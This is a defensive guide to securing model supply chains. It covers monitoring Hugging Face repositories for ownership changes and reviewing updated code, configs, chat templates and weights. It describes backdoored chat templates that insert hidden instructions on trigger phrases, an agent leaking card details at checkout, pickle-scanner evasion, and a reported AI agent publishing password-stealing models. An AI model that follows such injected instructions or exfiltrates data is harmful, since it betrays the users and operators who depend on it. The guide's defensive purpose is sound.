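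A small team can keep its copies in a cloud storage folder. Larger companies often run an internal registry, a server that their programs contact instead of the public hub. JFrog sells one called Artifactory, which can fetch models from Hugging Face through Xet. Some registries download and keep a copy of whatever a program requests, which speeds up later downloads but brings in versions that nobody has approved. A team that uses a registry should set it to serve only models with a manifest.

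Only the few people who approve models should be able to add files to the private copy, and nobody should be able to overwrite them. The servers need only read access. The manifests should be kept in a different system, so an intruder who alters the stored weights can't also alter the hashes.

Storage is fairly cheap. At an assumed price of 2.5 US cents per gigabyte per month, a 140 GB model costs $3.50 a month, and ten versions cost $35. The support assistant's 8-billion-parameter base model takes up about 16 GB, and its adapter adds almost nothing. Storage systems such as Xet keep identical chunks only once, which reduces the cost when versions share data. According to JFrog, which has a product to sell, a family of models may share 95% of its weights. The saving is smaller when a publisher has retrained the whole model, since that changes nearly every weight.

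The larger drawback is that a private copy keeps the team from noticing changes to the original. If ExampleLab fixed a flaw in its remote code, or the hub removed a model because it contained malware, the team's servers would keep using the old copy. Without a private copy, the removal would at least cause an error.

Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 (22.1%) of the flagged models they studied still appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. One of them, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects even though scanners had flagged its pickle file as unsafe. Five of those projects distributed container images (ready-to-run software packages) that included the model.

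Someone on the team therefore has to keep watching the original repositories. A daily script can check whether each repository still exists on the hub and whether its `main` branch has a new commit, then report any change to a named person without downloading the new files. That person should also read the publisher's announcements and the hub's security notices.

If a warning gives the hash of a malicious file, the appliance company can search its manifests for that hash, whatever the file's name or download site. If the company also records which manifest each server used at its last start, it can find every server running the file.

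## Detecting that a repository has changed owner

A repository changes control when someone new can decide what it contains. This can happen through an open transfer, or with no change of name when an organisation adds an administrator or a volunteer gives a stranger the account password. The hub can report only some of these changes, so a team also has to look for less direct signs.

### Signs of a new owner

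| Sign | Where a team can see it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a new namespace | A redirect from the old name | A company renames itself |
| The old owner is missing | A 404 error on the owner's page | Two organisations merge |
| A new account holds the old name | An identifier or creation date that differs from the team's record | The owner deletes everything and starts again |
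| An organisation has new members | The organisation's page | It has hired someone |
| A new person is uploading files | The commit history | A colleague takes over the work |
| Someone else has signed the files | A failed signature check | The publisher changes its email provider |
| Uploads resume after a long silence | The dates in the commit history | A volunteer has some free time |

Hugging Face's ordinary notifications cover few of these signs. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, users who "watch" a person or organisation receive messages about discussions, comments and pull requests. In *Is that possible?*, a user replying to JoonSumisu complains that watching doesn't reveal new uploads unless they came through a pull request. Following an account adds its public activity to the user's home feed, according to Hugging Face's feedback page for *Follow*, but a busy engineer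 could easily miss an upload there.

Webhooks, which are automatic messages that the hub sends to a web address the team chooses, are more useful. Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains that users can set one on any repository, including other people's. The messages report when someone moves, deletes or updates the repository. If a branch or tag now points to a different commit, the message gives the old and new hashes, so the team can see that an owner has moved a release tag.

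Each message also contains an identifier for the repository and another for its owner. If a stranger registered `ExampleLab` and created a new `Base-8B`, the name would match the team's records, but the identifiers should differ. Hugging Face doesn't promise that identifiers are permanent, so before relying on them, a team should move, delete and recreate a repository of its own to see when they change.

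Webhooks also leave out useful information. The documentation lists no event for a deleted account or a new organisation member. A message about a new commit doesn't name the person who uploaded it, so the team has to look in the commit history. An unfamiliar name there is worth investigating, but a familiar name is only weak evidence that the usual person uploaded the commit, because Git lets people choose the name and email address on their commits. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* shows how to set both.

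### A monitoring procedure

When a team approves a model, it should save the following details with the manifest:

1. The repository's full name, identifier and creation date, and the owner's identifier.
2. Every branch and tag, with the commit it points to. The library function `list_repo_refs` lists them all.
3. The organisation's visible members and the people who made recent commits.
4. The signer's identity, if the publisher signs its models.
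5. The date of the last commit and the usual time between commits.
6. A way to reach the publisher outside the hub, such as an email address on its own website.

The team should collect the contact details at this point because a new owner could later replace those on the model's page.

The history of browser extensions suggests checking a repository's owner every day. QuickLens's listed owner changed 16 days before the malicious update. LayerX gives dates for eight other extensions, where the gap ranged from 4 to 134 days, with a median of 31. A daily check would have given some warning in all nine cases, while a weekly check could have missed the shortest gap and a monthly one could have missed five. The attackers in LayerX's cases registered the web addresses for their servers only 2 to 11 days before the malicious updates, so for much of the gap the change of owner may have been the only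 warning sign.

A team that pins its models has more time to respond than QuickLens's users did, because its servers keep running the approved version. In 16 days, the team could contact the previous owner and find any download call that still lacks a pin.

Webhooks react fastest, but a team shouldn't rely on them alone. Hugging Face limits each webhook to 1,000 messages in 24 hours, and new pull requests count towards the limit, so a flood of them could use it up. Webhooks also belong to a personal account, not an organisation, so alerts could stop when an employee leaves. The team should set them up from an account kept for this purpose. It should also run a daily script that looks up every repository and compares the result with the saved details. Checking each organisation's members weekly is probably enough.

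When something differs, the team should do the following:

1. Freeze updates, so that nobody changes the pin or adds a new version to the private copy. This costs little because the application keeps running.
2. Contact the publisher through the saved channel and not through the repository's discussion page, which a new owner would control. Ask who can now upload files and whether the publisher made the latest commit.
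3. If the publisher confirms a harmless change, such as a new company name, update the record and lift the freeze.
4. If there is a new owner, or nobody replies, give the next version the same full review as a model the team has never used.
5. If the answers suggest a hostile takeover, tell the hub and find out whether any server has downloaded a recent version.

### Checking for a redirect

Most programs follow redirects without telling anyone, so this check needs a few extra steps:

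1. Request the model's old name with automatic redirects turned off.
2. If the hub answers with a 307, save the new name and look up the old owner's page.
3. If the old owner still exists, ask them whether they moved the model. Once they confirm it, put the new name in the code and keep the same pinned commit.
4. If the old owner is gone, do this urgently, because a stranger may be able to register the name. Confirm the move through the new owner's own website, then change the code.
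5. If the hub returns a repository directly, compare its identifier with the saved one. A different identifier means someone has created a new repository under the old name.
6. If the hub answers with a 404, use the private copy and keep checking.
7. Save each day's answer and compare it with the previous day's.

The last step detects a hijack that looks like a repair, where a repository address that returned a 307 or 404 starts returning a normal response. Finding the pinned commit in the repository doesn't rule out a hijack, because an attacker can copy the old commits.

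### What extension users can see

Browsers do not notify users when an extension changes owner, as Chipp.in notes, but the Chrome Web Store lists a developer for each extension. A free extension called Under New Management checks the user's installed extensions for changes in developer information and shows a red badge if it finds any. Its Chrome Web Store page lists 9,000 users and a last update in April 2024.

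User reviews on Extpose's *Under New Management* page are mixed. One user noticed redirected web traffic and used the tool to find the extension that "had been sold and ruined". Others received no notifications and had to open the tool to see changes. One called it abandoned and wrote that its database had last changed in October 2024. Android Authority's *This browser extension warns you about sketchiness from your favorite add-ons* still recommended it in March 2026. If the complaint about the database is right, users may have taken the absence of a warning badge as good news when nothing was checking their extensions. A team's own monitoring script should send a short message every day, even when it finds no changes, so that people notice if it stops.

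The developer field matters because little else changes when a Chrome extension is transferred. In *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*, Patrick Kettner told CB (2024) that a transfer doesn't affect the Featured badge or the extension's creation date. Aleksei (2022) learned on the same forum that the reviews and ratings stay and that existing users keep receiving updates.

Microsoft asks both parties to confirm a transfer in its Edge store, and the transfer typically takes about three weeks. The listing keeps the old owner's name until the new owner publishes an update, so a tool that reads the owner's name gives no warning if that update is malicious.

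Firefox has almost the opposite arrangement. Mozilla's *Add-on ownership* tells owners to add the new owner's email address and remove their own, with no need to involve Mozilla. Mozilla's *Firefox Add-on Distribution Agreement* (2021) did forbid developers to transfer their rights without written approval, though a new version was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The ownership instructions suggest that approval was not a barrier in practice.

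| Site | Who approves a transfer | What users can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store | Google's support staff, on request | New developer details |
| Edge | Microsoft, after both parties confirm | The old owner's name until the next update |
| Firefox | The current owner | A new name in the list of authors |
| GitHub | The current owner, and the new one if it is a personal account | A redirect from the old name |
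| Hugging Face | The current owner in most cases, or support staff between two people | A redirect from the old name |

According to GitHub's *Transferring a repository*, a person offered a repository has one day to accept it and controls it as soon as they do.

### Linking owners by the timing of updates

An attacker who controls many extensions can give each one a different developer name, different code and different web addresses. In *Time Is of the Essence*, Olsson (2026) looked for such groups by their update dates instead. The method converts each extension's update history into a time series and groups extensions with similar histories, because extensions under common control tend to change together.

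Olsson applied it to Chrome Web Store data from 2022 to 2025 and found a campaign of 146 extensions that sent users to malicious advertising. Nobody had previously reported 65 of them, which had over two million users in total. The attackers often published updates that changed almost nothing, because each update gave the extension a chance to open a web page of their choosing.

A model hub could try the same method, since it has the date of every commit. A team that uses a volunteer's adapter could also investigate if the adapter starts to change within minutes of several unrelated repositories. But repositories can change together for innocent reasons. For example, many volunteers publish GGUF versions of a popular model within hours of its release, so matching dates would need support from other evidence.

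### Changes that monitoring misses

If the volunteer sells the account with its password, none of the saved identifiers change. Unless the volunteer signed the adapter and kept the signing identity, the only clue may be an upload after a long gap. The team can ask the volunteer, but someone who sold an account may not answer honestly.

When one company buys another outright, the acquired company's hub account may keep the same name, members and signing identity. The sale may still appear in the press or a company register, so a team should follow news about the companies it depends on. However, small companies often change hands without any announcement.

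A stolen token doesn't change the owner either, but the publisher's answer about the latest commit should reveal the thief's upload.

Extension stores have a similar gap. A seller could give a buyer control of a Chrome extension by inviting them to the developer account, without requesting a transfer. Dunk (2026), in *PSA*, announced new roles for people who share an account, and Google's *Share ownership* shows that even an "Item Manager", the second-lowest of the four roles, can upload new versions.

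### An invented example: false alarms from 400 repositories

In this invented example, a large company watches 400 model repositories. It expects one hostile takeover every two years and sees the following alerts in an average month.

| Alert | Number a month | Time to check each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New organisation member | 30 | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| New commit author | 24 | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
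| First upload in six months | 10 | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Redirect to a new name | 4 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Missing owner | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Different identifier or signer | 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 70 | | 14 hours |

The team could spare fourteen hours a month, but it would review 1,680 alerts in two years to find one takeover. After a few hundred harmless alerts, people would probably start closing them without reading them.

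The team could instead send a person only the six alerts a month from the last three kinds, and log the other 64. It would also send an alert when two different weak signs appear on the same repository in one month. If the signs were independent, this would happen by chance about three times a month. The real figure would be higher, because new employees often join an organisation and then start uploading. At three a month, the total would fall from 70 alerts a month to 9, or 216 over two years.

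This rule would miss the volunteer's sale, which might show only one weak sign. As an exception, the team could look at every alert from repositories that contain remote code or belong to a single person.

Monitoring extensions in practice involves a similar choice. Wilkins, in *Moving up the Assemblyline*, describes five rules that the security company Red Canary tried on 2,850 pairs of old and new extension versions. The rules detect changes in the code, not the owner. The strictest flagged about 9% of the pairs, or roughly 260, and caught four of five known malicious updates, including QuickLens's. A looser rule caught all five but flagged about 35% of the pairs, or roughly 1,000.

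### What only the hubs can do

A hub could permanently retire the name of a deleted account. Nobody could then re-register `ExampleLab`, which would protect even teams that had never heard of the problem. But someone who deleted an account by mistake couldn't get the name back, and a project like Debian might find its name retired because a stranger had registered it and then deleted the account. The hub would also have to keep a record of people who had asked to leave, though only their account names. Hugging Face could reduce these problems by retiring only names whose models people had downloaded, and by letting former owners prove who they are. Of the changes a hub could make, this one has the strongest case, because it stops attackers from taking over deleted names and inconveniences few people.

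Hubs could also tell users about transfers. Mozilla has done part of this since about 2015. In jorgev's *Add-on ownership changes need to be indicated to reviewers / admins*, Mozilla's developers planned to log ownership changes for extension reviewers and email the old and new owners, because some extensions had received harmful updates after changing hands. Users get no such message, and Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* don't require the new owner to send one. Chrome developers must now notify users if they change how an extension handles data, according to CyberInsider, but a sale alone isn't such a change.

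Publicly announcing transfers could expose people who move their work to a new account to escape harassment or to stop using a former name, if the notice links the two accounts. A hub could avoid this by giving the date of a transfer without the names. Announcements could also lower the price an honest seller gets, if users leave as soon as they hear of a sale. Some sellers would then hand over the account password instead of making a formal transfer, and users would know less than before.

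The third option is for the hub to delay or review the first update after a transfer. Reviewers are already busy. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) writes that a sharp rise in submissions had slowed Google's reviews. Much of the burden would fall on honest owners, especially if a new owner needed to fix a security flaw quickly. Support queues can already be slow. In *URGENT*, Jay (2026), a developer locked out of an account by an old phone number, describes trying for more than 40 days to get an extension transferred.

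An attacker could also publish a harmless first update and save the malicious one for later, so the hub would have to check every update for some time after a sale. One of the attackers LayerX described waited 134 days.

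## Reviewing changes to code, configuration and chat templates

A team can't always determine through monitoring whether a new commit comes from a trusted publisher, a thief or a new owner, but reviewing the update helps in all three cases. The reviewer compares the new version with the approved one and studies the differences, called the update delta. Nearly all of a model's bytes are weights, so the part a person can read is usually short.

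### Fetching and listing the changes

The reviewer should not load the new version to see what is in it, because remote code and pickle files can run during loading. Git can fetch the files without running them. The reviewer should use a machine that holds no passwords or access tokens, and work through these steps:

1. Clone the repository with `GIT_LFS_SKIP_SMUDGE=1` set. Small files arrive in full, and each large file arrives as a pointer with its hash and size.
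2. Check that the approved commit is still there. If it is missing, find out why and compare the new files with the private copy instead.
3. Run `git diff --name-status` with the approved hash and the new hash. Git marks each added file with A, each modified one with M and each deleted one with D.
4. Run `git diff --text` with the same two hashes to print every changed line.
5. Write down the new commit's full hash, so that the team adopts the version it reviewed and not a later one.

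Reviewers should compare the new version with the last approved one, even if the owner has made many commits in between. An attacker could spread a harmful change over ten small commits with dull descriptions, but comparing the two versions directly shows the whole change.

The `--text` option matters because the repository's `.gitattributes` settings file can make Git treat a Python file as binary. Git would then report that the file had changed without showing the changes. Some invisible characters can also make code look different on screen from what the computer runs. A reviewer should search the changed lines for these characters and ask why any are there.

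GGUF files need an extra step because Git shows only a new pointer for them. The reviewer has to download the file and extract the settings and chat template with a tool that reads the header without running the model. Fogel and colleagues released such a tool, which extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and prints the lines that differ.

### Sorting the files by what they can do

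| What the file can do | Examples | How to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Run on the team's machine | Python files, pickle files, shell scripts | Read every changed line of code; refuse pickle |
| Install other software | `requirements.txt` | Check each new package and version |
| Choose what the library loads | `config.json`, `adapter_config.json` | Read every changed entry |
| Change the text that the model receives or the user reads | Chat template, tokenizer files | Read the template; compare the tokenizer's output on sample texts |
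| Change how the model behaves | safetensors and GGUF weights | Check the format and size, then test |
| Tell people what to do | `README.md` | Look for new commands or loading instructions |

The reviewer should start at the top of the table, where a single bad line can do the most damage. A pickle file still works if its extension is changed, so each file's first few bytes are worth checking as well as its extension.

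Documentation belongs on the list because people follow its instructions. The page for the fake privacy-filter model described earlier had instructions to run the script that infected users' computers.

### Changes that stop an update

The team should hold an update that contains any of the changes below until someone on the team understands the change. Most of these changes have an innocent explanation, and waiting does little harm while the servers keep running the approved version.

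| Change | What the reviewer sees | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| New remote code | An added or edited Python file | A bug fix |
| A configuration entry that points to code | A new `auto_map` entry, or the name of another repository | A new type of layer |
| A switch from safetensors to pickle | A deleted `.safetensors` file and a new `.bin` or `.pt` file | An old conversion script |
| Network calls | Code that opens a web address, starts another program or decodes hidden text | A download of extra data |
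| Extra bytes after the last tensor | A file larger than its header accounts for | Padding of a few bytes in a GGUF file |

The team should ask the publisher for an explanation through the contact details it saved earlier, then check the explanation against the code. For example, when ExampleLab changed its remote code to request a kernel by commit hash, the new line did only what the company had asked for.

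Configuration files often contain harmless references to other repositories, so someone checking a model for the first time has many to look at. A reviewer who compares two versions only has to explain the new references. Some of these deserve attention even with `trust_remote_code` off, because of loader flaws like those described earlier.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a safetensors file has extra bytes after its last tensor (a block of weights). The file begins with 8 bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists where each tensor starts and ends, and the tensors follow. In the support assistant's March adapter, the header takes up 34,088 bytes and the tensors 33,554,432. Adding the first 8 bytes gives 33,588,528, the size in the manifest, so there are no extra bytes.

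The official safetensors library refuses to open a file with leftover bytes, but programs that run GGUF models may ignore them, as they did with Mir2k's trojan. Checking a file's size for leftover bytes is more reliable than searching for a known program, since Mir2k had compressed one of the trojan's two copies, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

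### Reading a chat template

Most chat templates go through the conversation one message at a time. For each message, they check who is speaking, write the marker for that speaker and copy in the message. They may also list the tools the model can use. At the end, they write the marker for the start of the model's answer.

Most of the decisions in an ordinary chat template depend on who is speaking. The backdoored templates that Fogel and colleagues built also check the user's latest message for a phrase and add an instruction if it appears, so a reviewer should look for that combination. Some legitimate templates also search messages for fixed text, for example to remove a model's earlier reasoning, but they don't need to add instructions in response to an ordinary English phrase.

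*From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes how this research grew from a demonstration on one model into a study of 18, which the researchers submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger phrase. The phrase was "please answer precisely", which a real user might easily type.

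Accuracy fell sharply only when the model used the altered template and the input contained the phrase. It fell to 15% on average, but the drop varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B fell only from 90% to 68%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model said Aldous Huxley wrote *1984*. In tests where the attack tried to make models include the attacker's web address, it succeeded 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded.

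The researchers ran all 18 models on one engine, llama.cpp, and repeated the tests with three of them on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because every engine runs the template before the model receives the prompt. Changing engines is therefore unlikely to help a defender.

A trigger can come from a website instead of the user. In another test, an AI agent shopped on a mock website with invented card details, and the template was set to activate when the words "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared. In all four trials that reached checkout, the agent sent the details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached checkout, the agent sent nothing.

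Defences against hostile text in web pages and emails did little to stop the altered templates. The most effective one cut the attack's success on one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped that model from completing any of its ordinary tasks. Reading the template takes less effort and works better, unless the attacker has disguised the added lines. Fogel and colleagues note that Jinja offers ways to disguise them, such as encoding the trigger phrase. A reviewer should reject a template that decodes text or assembles a phrase from fragments, because formatting a conversation requires neither.

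A reviewer can also run the old and new templates on the same sample conversations and compare their output, without loading a model. This catches accidental changes but will probably miss a backdoor unless a sample contains the trigger. The reviewer can improve the odds by copying every piece of fixed text from the new template into the sample messages. The template should run in a sandbox, which limits what it can do to the machine. A malicious model found in November 2026 had a template that tried to break out and run code. The sandbox in Transformers blocks that attempt, according to ThreatRoundup, but servers that use plain Jinja do not.

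### Supplying a template of one's own

The template on a model's web page may not be the one a server uses. A GGUF repository often contains several files compressed to different degrees, each with its own copy of the template, so a clean template in one file doesn't mean the others are clean. In June 2025, Fogel and colleagues told Hugging Face how its web pages contributed to the risk. The company replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio's developers, whose program runs models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

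A team can avoid the problem by supplying its own template:

1. Extract the template from the exact file that the servers will load.
2. Compare it with the template in the original publisher's repository, and read every line that differs.
3. Save the approved text with the application's code and add its hash to the manifest.
4. Tell the software to use that copy. In Transformers, the program sets `tokenizer.chat_template` to the saved text. The llama.cpp server has an option called `--chat-template-file`.
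5. Run a sample conversation through the live server's settings and check that the resulting prompt matches the approved template's.

After that, a change to the template in the repository doesn't affect the application. That includes honest improvements, such as a fix to how the model calls tools, so someone still has to read the publisher's changes and copy over the useful ones. The team shouldn't write a template from scratch, because a mismatched template can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, according to research cited by Fogel and colleagues.

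Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparing templates with the publisher's original would work at scale, because many organisations customise theirs for good reasons and every customised template would raise an alarm. These false alarms are a serious problem for a hub with 3,130 different templates in its GGUF files, but much less so for a team that compares each new template with the one it last approved, since the approved copy already includes the team's own changes.

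### Evidence from browser extensions

Researchers have used browser extensions to test, on a much larger scale, whether malicious updates can be found by examining what changed between versions. For *You've Changed* (2020), Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos collected 922,684 versions of 209,653 Chrome extensions over six years. They first looked for extensions whose ratings had suddenly fallen and whose reviews contained words such as "malware". They then read the code from before and after the fall and confirmed that 45 extensions had turned malicious.

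They then reduced each update to a list of the sensitive browser functions it added, out of 55 that malicious extensions often misuse. A program grouped similar updates, and the researchers examined the groups that contained a known malicious extension. They found 143 more malicious extensions in 21 groups, with only two false alarms. Of these, 64 were still in the store, with about 2.5 million users in total. Only nine had user reviews that suggested anything suspicious, so checking reviews would have missed most of these extensions.

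The method finds updates that resemble known attacks, so an attacker with a new approach could evade it. It also required the researchers to read the changes to 200 extensions, which took about two months, partly because developers often compress their code in ways that make it hard to read. A team with a dozen models has far fewer updates to review, and it can refuse any code that it can't read.

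A more recent case shows how small a harmful change can be. Google removed an extension called AI Sidebar from its store in January 2026 for copying users' conversations with chatbots. The extension returned within two weeks without the copying code. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the operator released a clean version on 22 June and replaced it on 31 July with one containing 21 added lines. Those lines opened an advertising link every time the extension updated and again when a user removed it.

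Anyone who compared the two versions would have had only 21 lines to read, and a comment in the code described the link as "deliberately not on install". The harm was minor, but the link used a link-shortening service, so the operator could have sent users to a more dangerous page without publishing another update. The next version, on 17 August, changed one line to a different short link. The extension still had 200,000 users in late August.

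Automatic classifiers that analyze a whole extension have done less well outside the laboratory. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, trained three of them on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malicious and 63,598 presumed harmless. The best reached 98% accuracy on extensions set aside for testing. When the researchers ran the classifiers on 35,462 newer extensions from the store, all three flagged the same 1,131 as malicious. Google had already removed 28 of these. The researchers checked 200 of the others by hand and confirmed only 40 as malicious.

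The main reason seems to be that extensions change over time. When Rosenzweig and colleagues trained the classifiers without any malicious extensions from 2023, the classifiers missed between 54% and 79% of the malicious ones from that year, compared with 4% to 6% of the older ones. Nobody has run the classifiers and the delta method on the same extensions, so the two studies can't show which is better. But a high score on old examples is a poor reason to let a program approve updates without human review.

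### What model scanners catch

Hugging Face and several security companies scan models automatically, mostly for dangerous pickle files. A typical scanner reads a file without running it and checks the functions the file calls against a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can get past the scanner by calling an unlisted function with the same effect, or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't open. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 22 ways in which common machine-learning libraries end up loading pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of those.

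Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe ModelShield, a program that loads and runs each model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer. ModelShield then compares these requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and sending data of about the same size over the network.

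Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and Ali and Case checked how many of these the other scanners would have caught.

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Share of the 41 models caught |
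|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 56% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 93% |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | All, since it found them |

The last column makes ModelShield look better than it is, because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed. In the first test, ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 files. Most of those did nothing harmful when they ran, such as 16 that only printed a message, but nine failed because they needed Windows or a missing software package. Code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine could go undetected in the same way. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, so a team could run this kind of test on every update. ModelShield probably wouldn't detect a chat-template backdoor, because adding a sentence to a prompt requires no unusual request to the operating system.

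JFrog's case from November 2026, in which an AI agent published password-stealing models, also shows that a pickle scanner can miss a malicious model. The first model's `config.json` had an `auto_map` entry that pointed to the attacker's Python files, and two pickle files contained the same harmful code. Five hours later the account, under a new name, published a second model, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find. Hugging Face showed no warning. Anyone who looked at the file list would have seen at once that the weights were missing.

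The code sent whatever it stole to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers connect only to trusted sites might well have allowed this, because the servers need Hugging Face to download models. ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads. It also notes that PyTorch 2.6 and later would have blocked the two pickle files by default.

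Scanners are therefore useful for rejecting updates but not for approving them. A team should run at least one, investigate anything it flags, and read the changes even when the scanner finds nothing. Refusing pickle files blocks most of the attacks these scanners look for.

### The support adapter's update, line by line

In September, in the invented example, the stranger who took over the support adapter publishes a new version with the note "Better refund answers". A colleague at the appliance company fetches it without loading it and compares it with the March commit, since nobody at the company approved anything the stranger uploaded in between. Git lists four files:

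- M `README.md`
- M `adapter_config.json`
- M `adapter_model.safetensors`
- A `chat_template.jinja`

There is no Python or pickle file, and a scanner finds nothing. The colleague then reads every changed line.

| Change | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `README.md`, line 3: a new maintainer's name | Nothing | Ask the volunteer to confirm |
| `README.md`, line 18: "Load the tokenizer from this repository" replaces "Load the tokenizer from ExampleLab/Base-8B" | Makes anyone who follows the advice use the new chat template | Find out why |
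| `adapter_config.json`, line 9: `lora_alpha` goes from 32 to 64 | Doubles the adapter's scaling factor | Plausible after retraining, but needs testing |
| `chat_template.jinja`, lines 1–38 | The same as ExampleLab's template | Accept |
| `chat_template.jinja`, lines 39–41 | Check whether the customer's latest message contains "cancel my order" | Stop |
| `chat_template.jinja`, lines 42–43 | If it does, add an instruction to send the customer to an outside website | Reject |
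| `chat_template.jinja`, lines 44–52 | The same as the rest of ExampleLab's template | Accept |
| `adapter_model.safetensors`: a new hash and the same size | Changes the weights, with no extra bytes | Can't tell by reading |

The scaling factor is `lora_alpha` divided by the adapter's rank (16 here), so it rises from 2 to 4. This would double the adapter's change to the base model even with the old weights.

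An engineer points out that the assistant would never run the new template, because the assistant's code loads the tokenizer from ExampleLab. The company could take only the weights, which might give better refund answers. The colleague still rejects the whole update, because the person who wrote lines 39 to 43 also supplied the weights, and nobody can read weights to see what else they do.

The company keeps the March pin, reports the repository to Hugging Face and adds the hashes of the rejected files to a blocklist. It also searches its server records for any machine that has loaded one of the stranger's versions.

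Without those five lines in the template, the colleague would have had a new maintainer, a larger scaling factor and changed weights to consider. Nothing in the readable files would have justified rejecting the update, so the colleague would have had to test the weights to decide.

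## Reviewing changed weights and adapters

Nobody can read weights like code, because the model combines billions of them to produce each token, and the effect of any one depends on the others and on the input. Training also tends to spread a new behaviour over many weights. A reviewer can still measure which weights changed and by how much, check whether the changes fit the publisher's explanation, and run the old and new versions to see where their behaviour differs.

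### Comparing the numbers

A script can compare two versions of the weights without running either model. It can load one tensor at a time, so an ordinary computer can handle even a large model.

1. List the tensors in both versions with their names, shapes and number formats, all of which are in the safetensors header.
2. Hash each tensor separately to find the ones that changed.
3. For each changed tensor, divide the size of the change by the size of the old tensor. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.
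4. Do the same for each row of the tensor.
5. Compare the pattern with the publisher's stated reason.

The row-by-row check catches changes that an average hides. In a matrix with 4,096 rows of similar size, changing one row by 50% changes the whole matrix by only 0.5/√4,096, or about 0.8%. Changing every number by about 0.8% would give the same figure. Tanveer's backdoors used sparse edits, which are easier to see row by row.

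| Stated reason | What should have changed | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the documentation | No tensors | Any changed tensor |
| Converted 32-bit numbers to bfloat16, a 16-bit format | Most numbers, each by less than 0.4% | Larger changes |
| Added new tokens | The tables that link tokens to the model's internal numbers | Changes in the middle layers |
| Merged an adapter into the base model | Only the matrices that the adapter covers | Changes anywhere else |
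| Retrained on more data | Most or all of the trained tensors | A change limited to a few rows |

Retraining is the hardest explanation for changed weights to check because it can account for almost any pattern of changes. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored versions of two Qwen models, along with clean versions that had the same training without the poisoned examples. They measured how far the distribution of values in each tensor had moved from the original model's. The backdoored version had moved 2.20 times as far as the clean one for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.46 times as far for the 8-billion-parameter model.

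However, the clean 8-billion-parameter model's weights had moved about four times as far as the backdoored smaller one's, so a defender can't use a single distance threshold to flag suspicious models. They would need to train a clean version with the publisher's recipe for comparison. A hub might be able to do that, but most teams can't, and the publisher could misstate the recipe.

### Comparing two adapters

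An adapter needs a different comparison because the model never uses its two matrices separately. With LoRA, the model computes with

*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *W* is the original matrix, *r* is the adapter's rank and *α* is the `lora_alpha` setting in its configuration.

Different pairs of *B* and *A* can have the same product. If someone doubles every number in *B* and halves every number in *A*, the file gets a new hash and nearly all its contents change, but *BA* stays the same and so does the model's behaviour. More generally, for any invertible *r* by *r* matrix *M*, the pair *BM* and *M*⁻¹*A* has the same product as *B* and *A*. Comparing the files number by number can therefore show large differences even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

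The opposite can happen too. The doubled `lora_alpha` in the support adapter's September update would have changed the model even if every weight had stayed the same. The reviewer should therefore compare the scaled products:

*D* = (*α*₂/*r*)*B*₂*A*₂ − (*α*₁/*r*)*B*₁*A*₁

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can change the model's internal numbers. Each product has rank at most *r*, so *D* has rank at most 2*r*. For two rank-16 adapters to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, *D* has at most 32 such directions. A script can therefore avoid building *D* in full. It places *B*₁ and *B*₂ side by side, stacks *A*₁ and *A*₂, and reduces the calculation to a 32 by 32 matrix with the same non-zero singular values as *D*. These values are the sizes of the change in each direction. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues,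 2026) uses the same shortcut for single adapters.

The support adapter's tensors take up 33,554,432 bytes. At two bytes per number, that makes 128 pairs of matrices with 131,072 numbers in each pair, so the script produces 128 sets of singular values. The values show where the update is strongest, but a harmful change can be small and low-rank.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

The reviewer can learn more by running the approved version and the new one side by side. Both should run on an isolated machine with fake passwords and tools that record the model's requests without carrying them out.

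1. Collect real inputs from past use. Add tasks for everything the model is able to do, including calling tools and writing code, and requests that it should refuse.
2. Give both versions the same prompts, template and settings. Set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, to zero.
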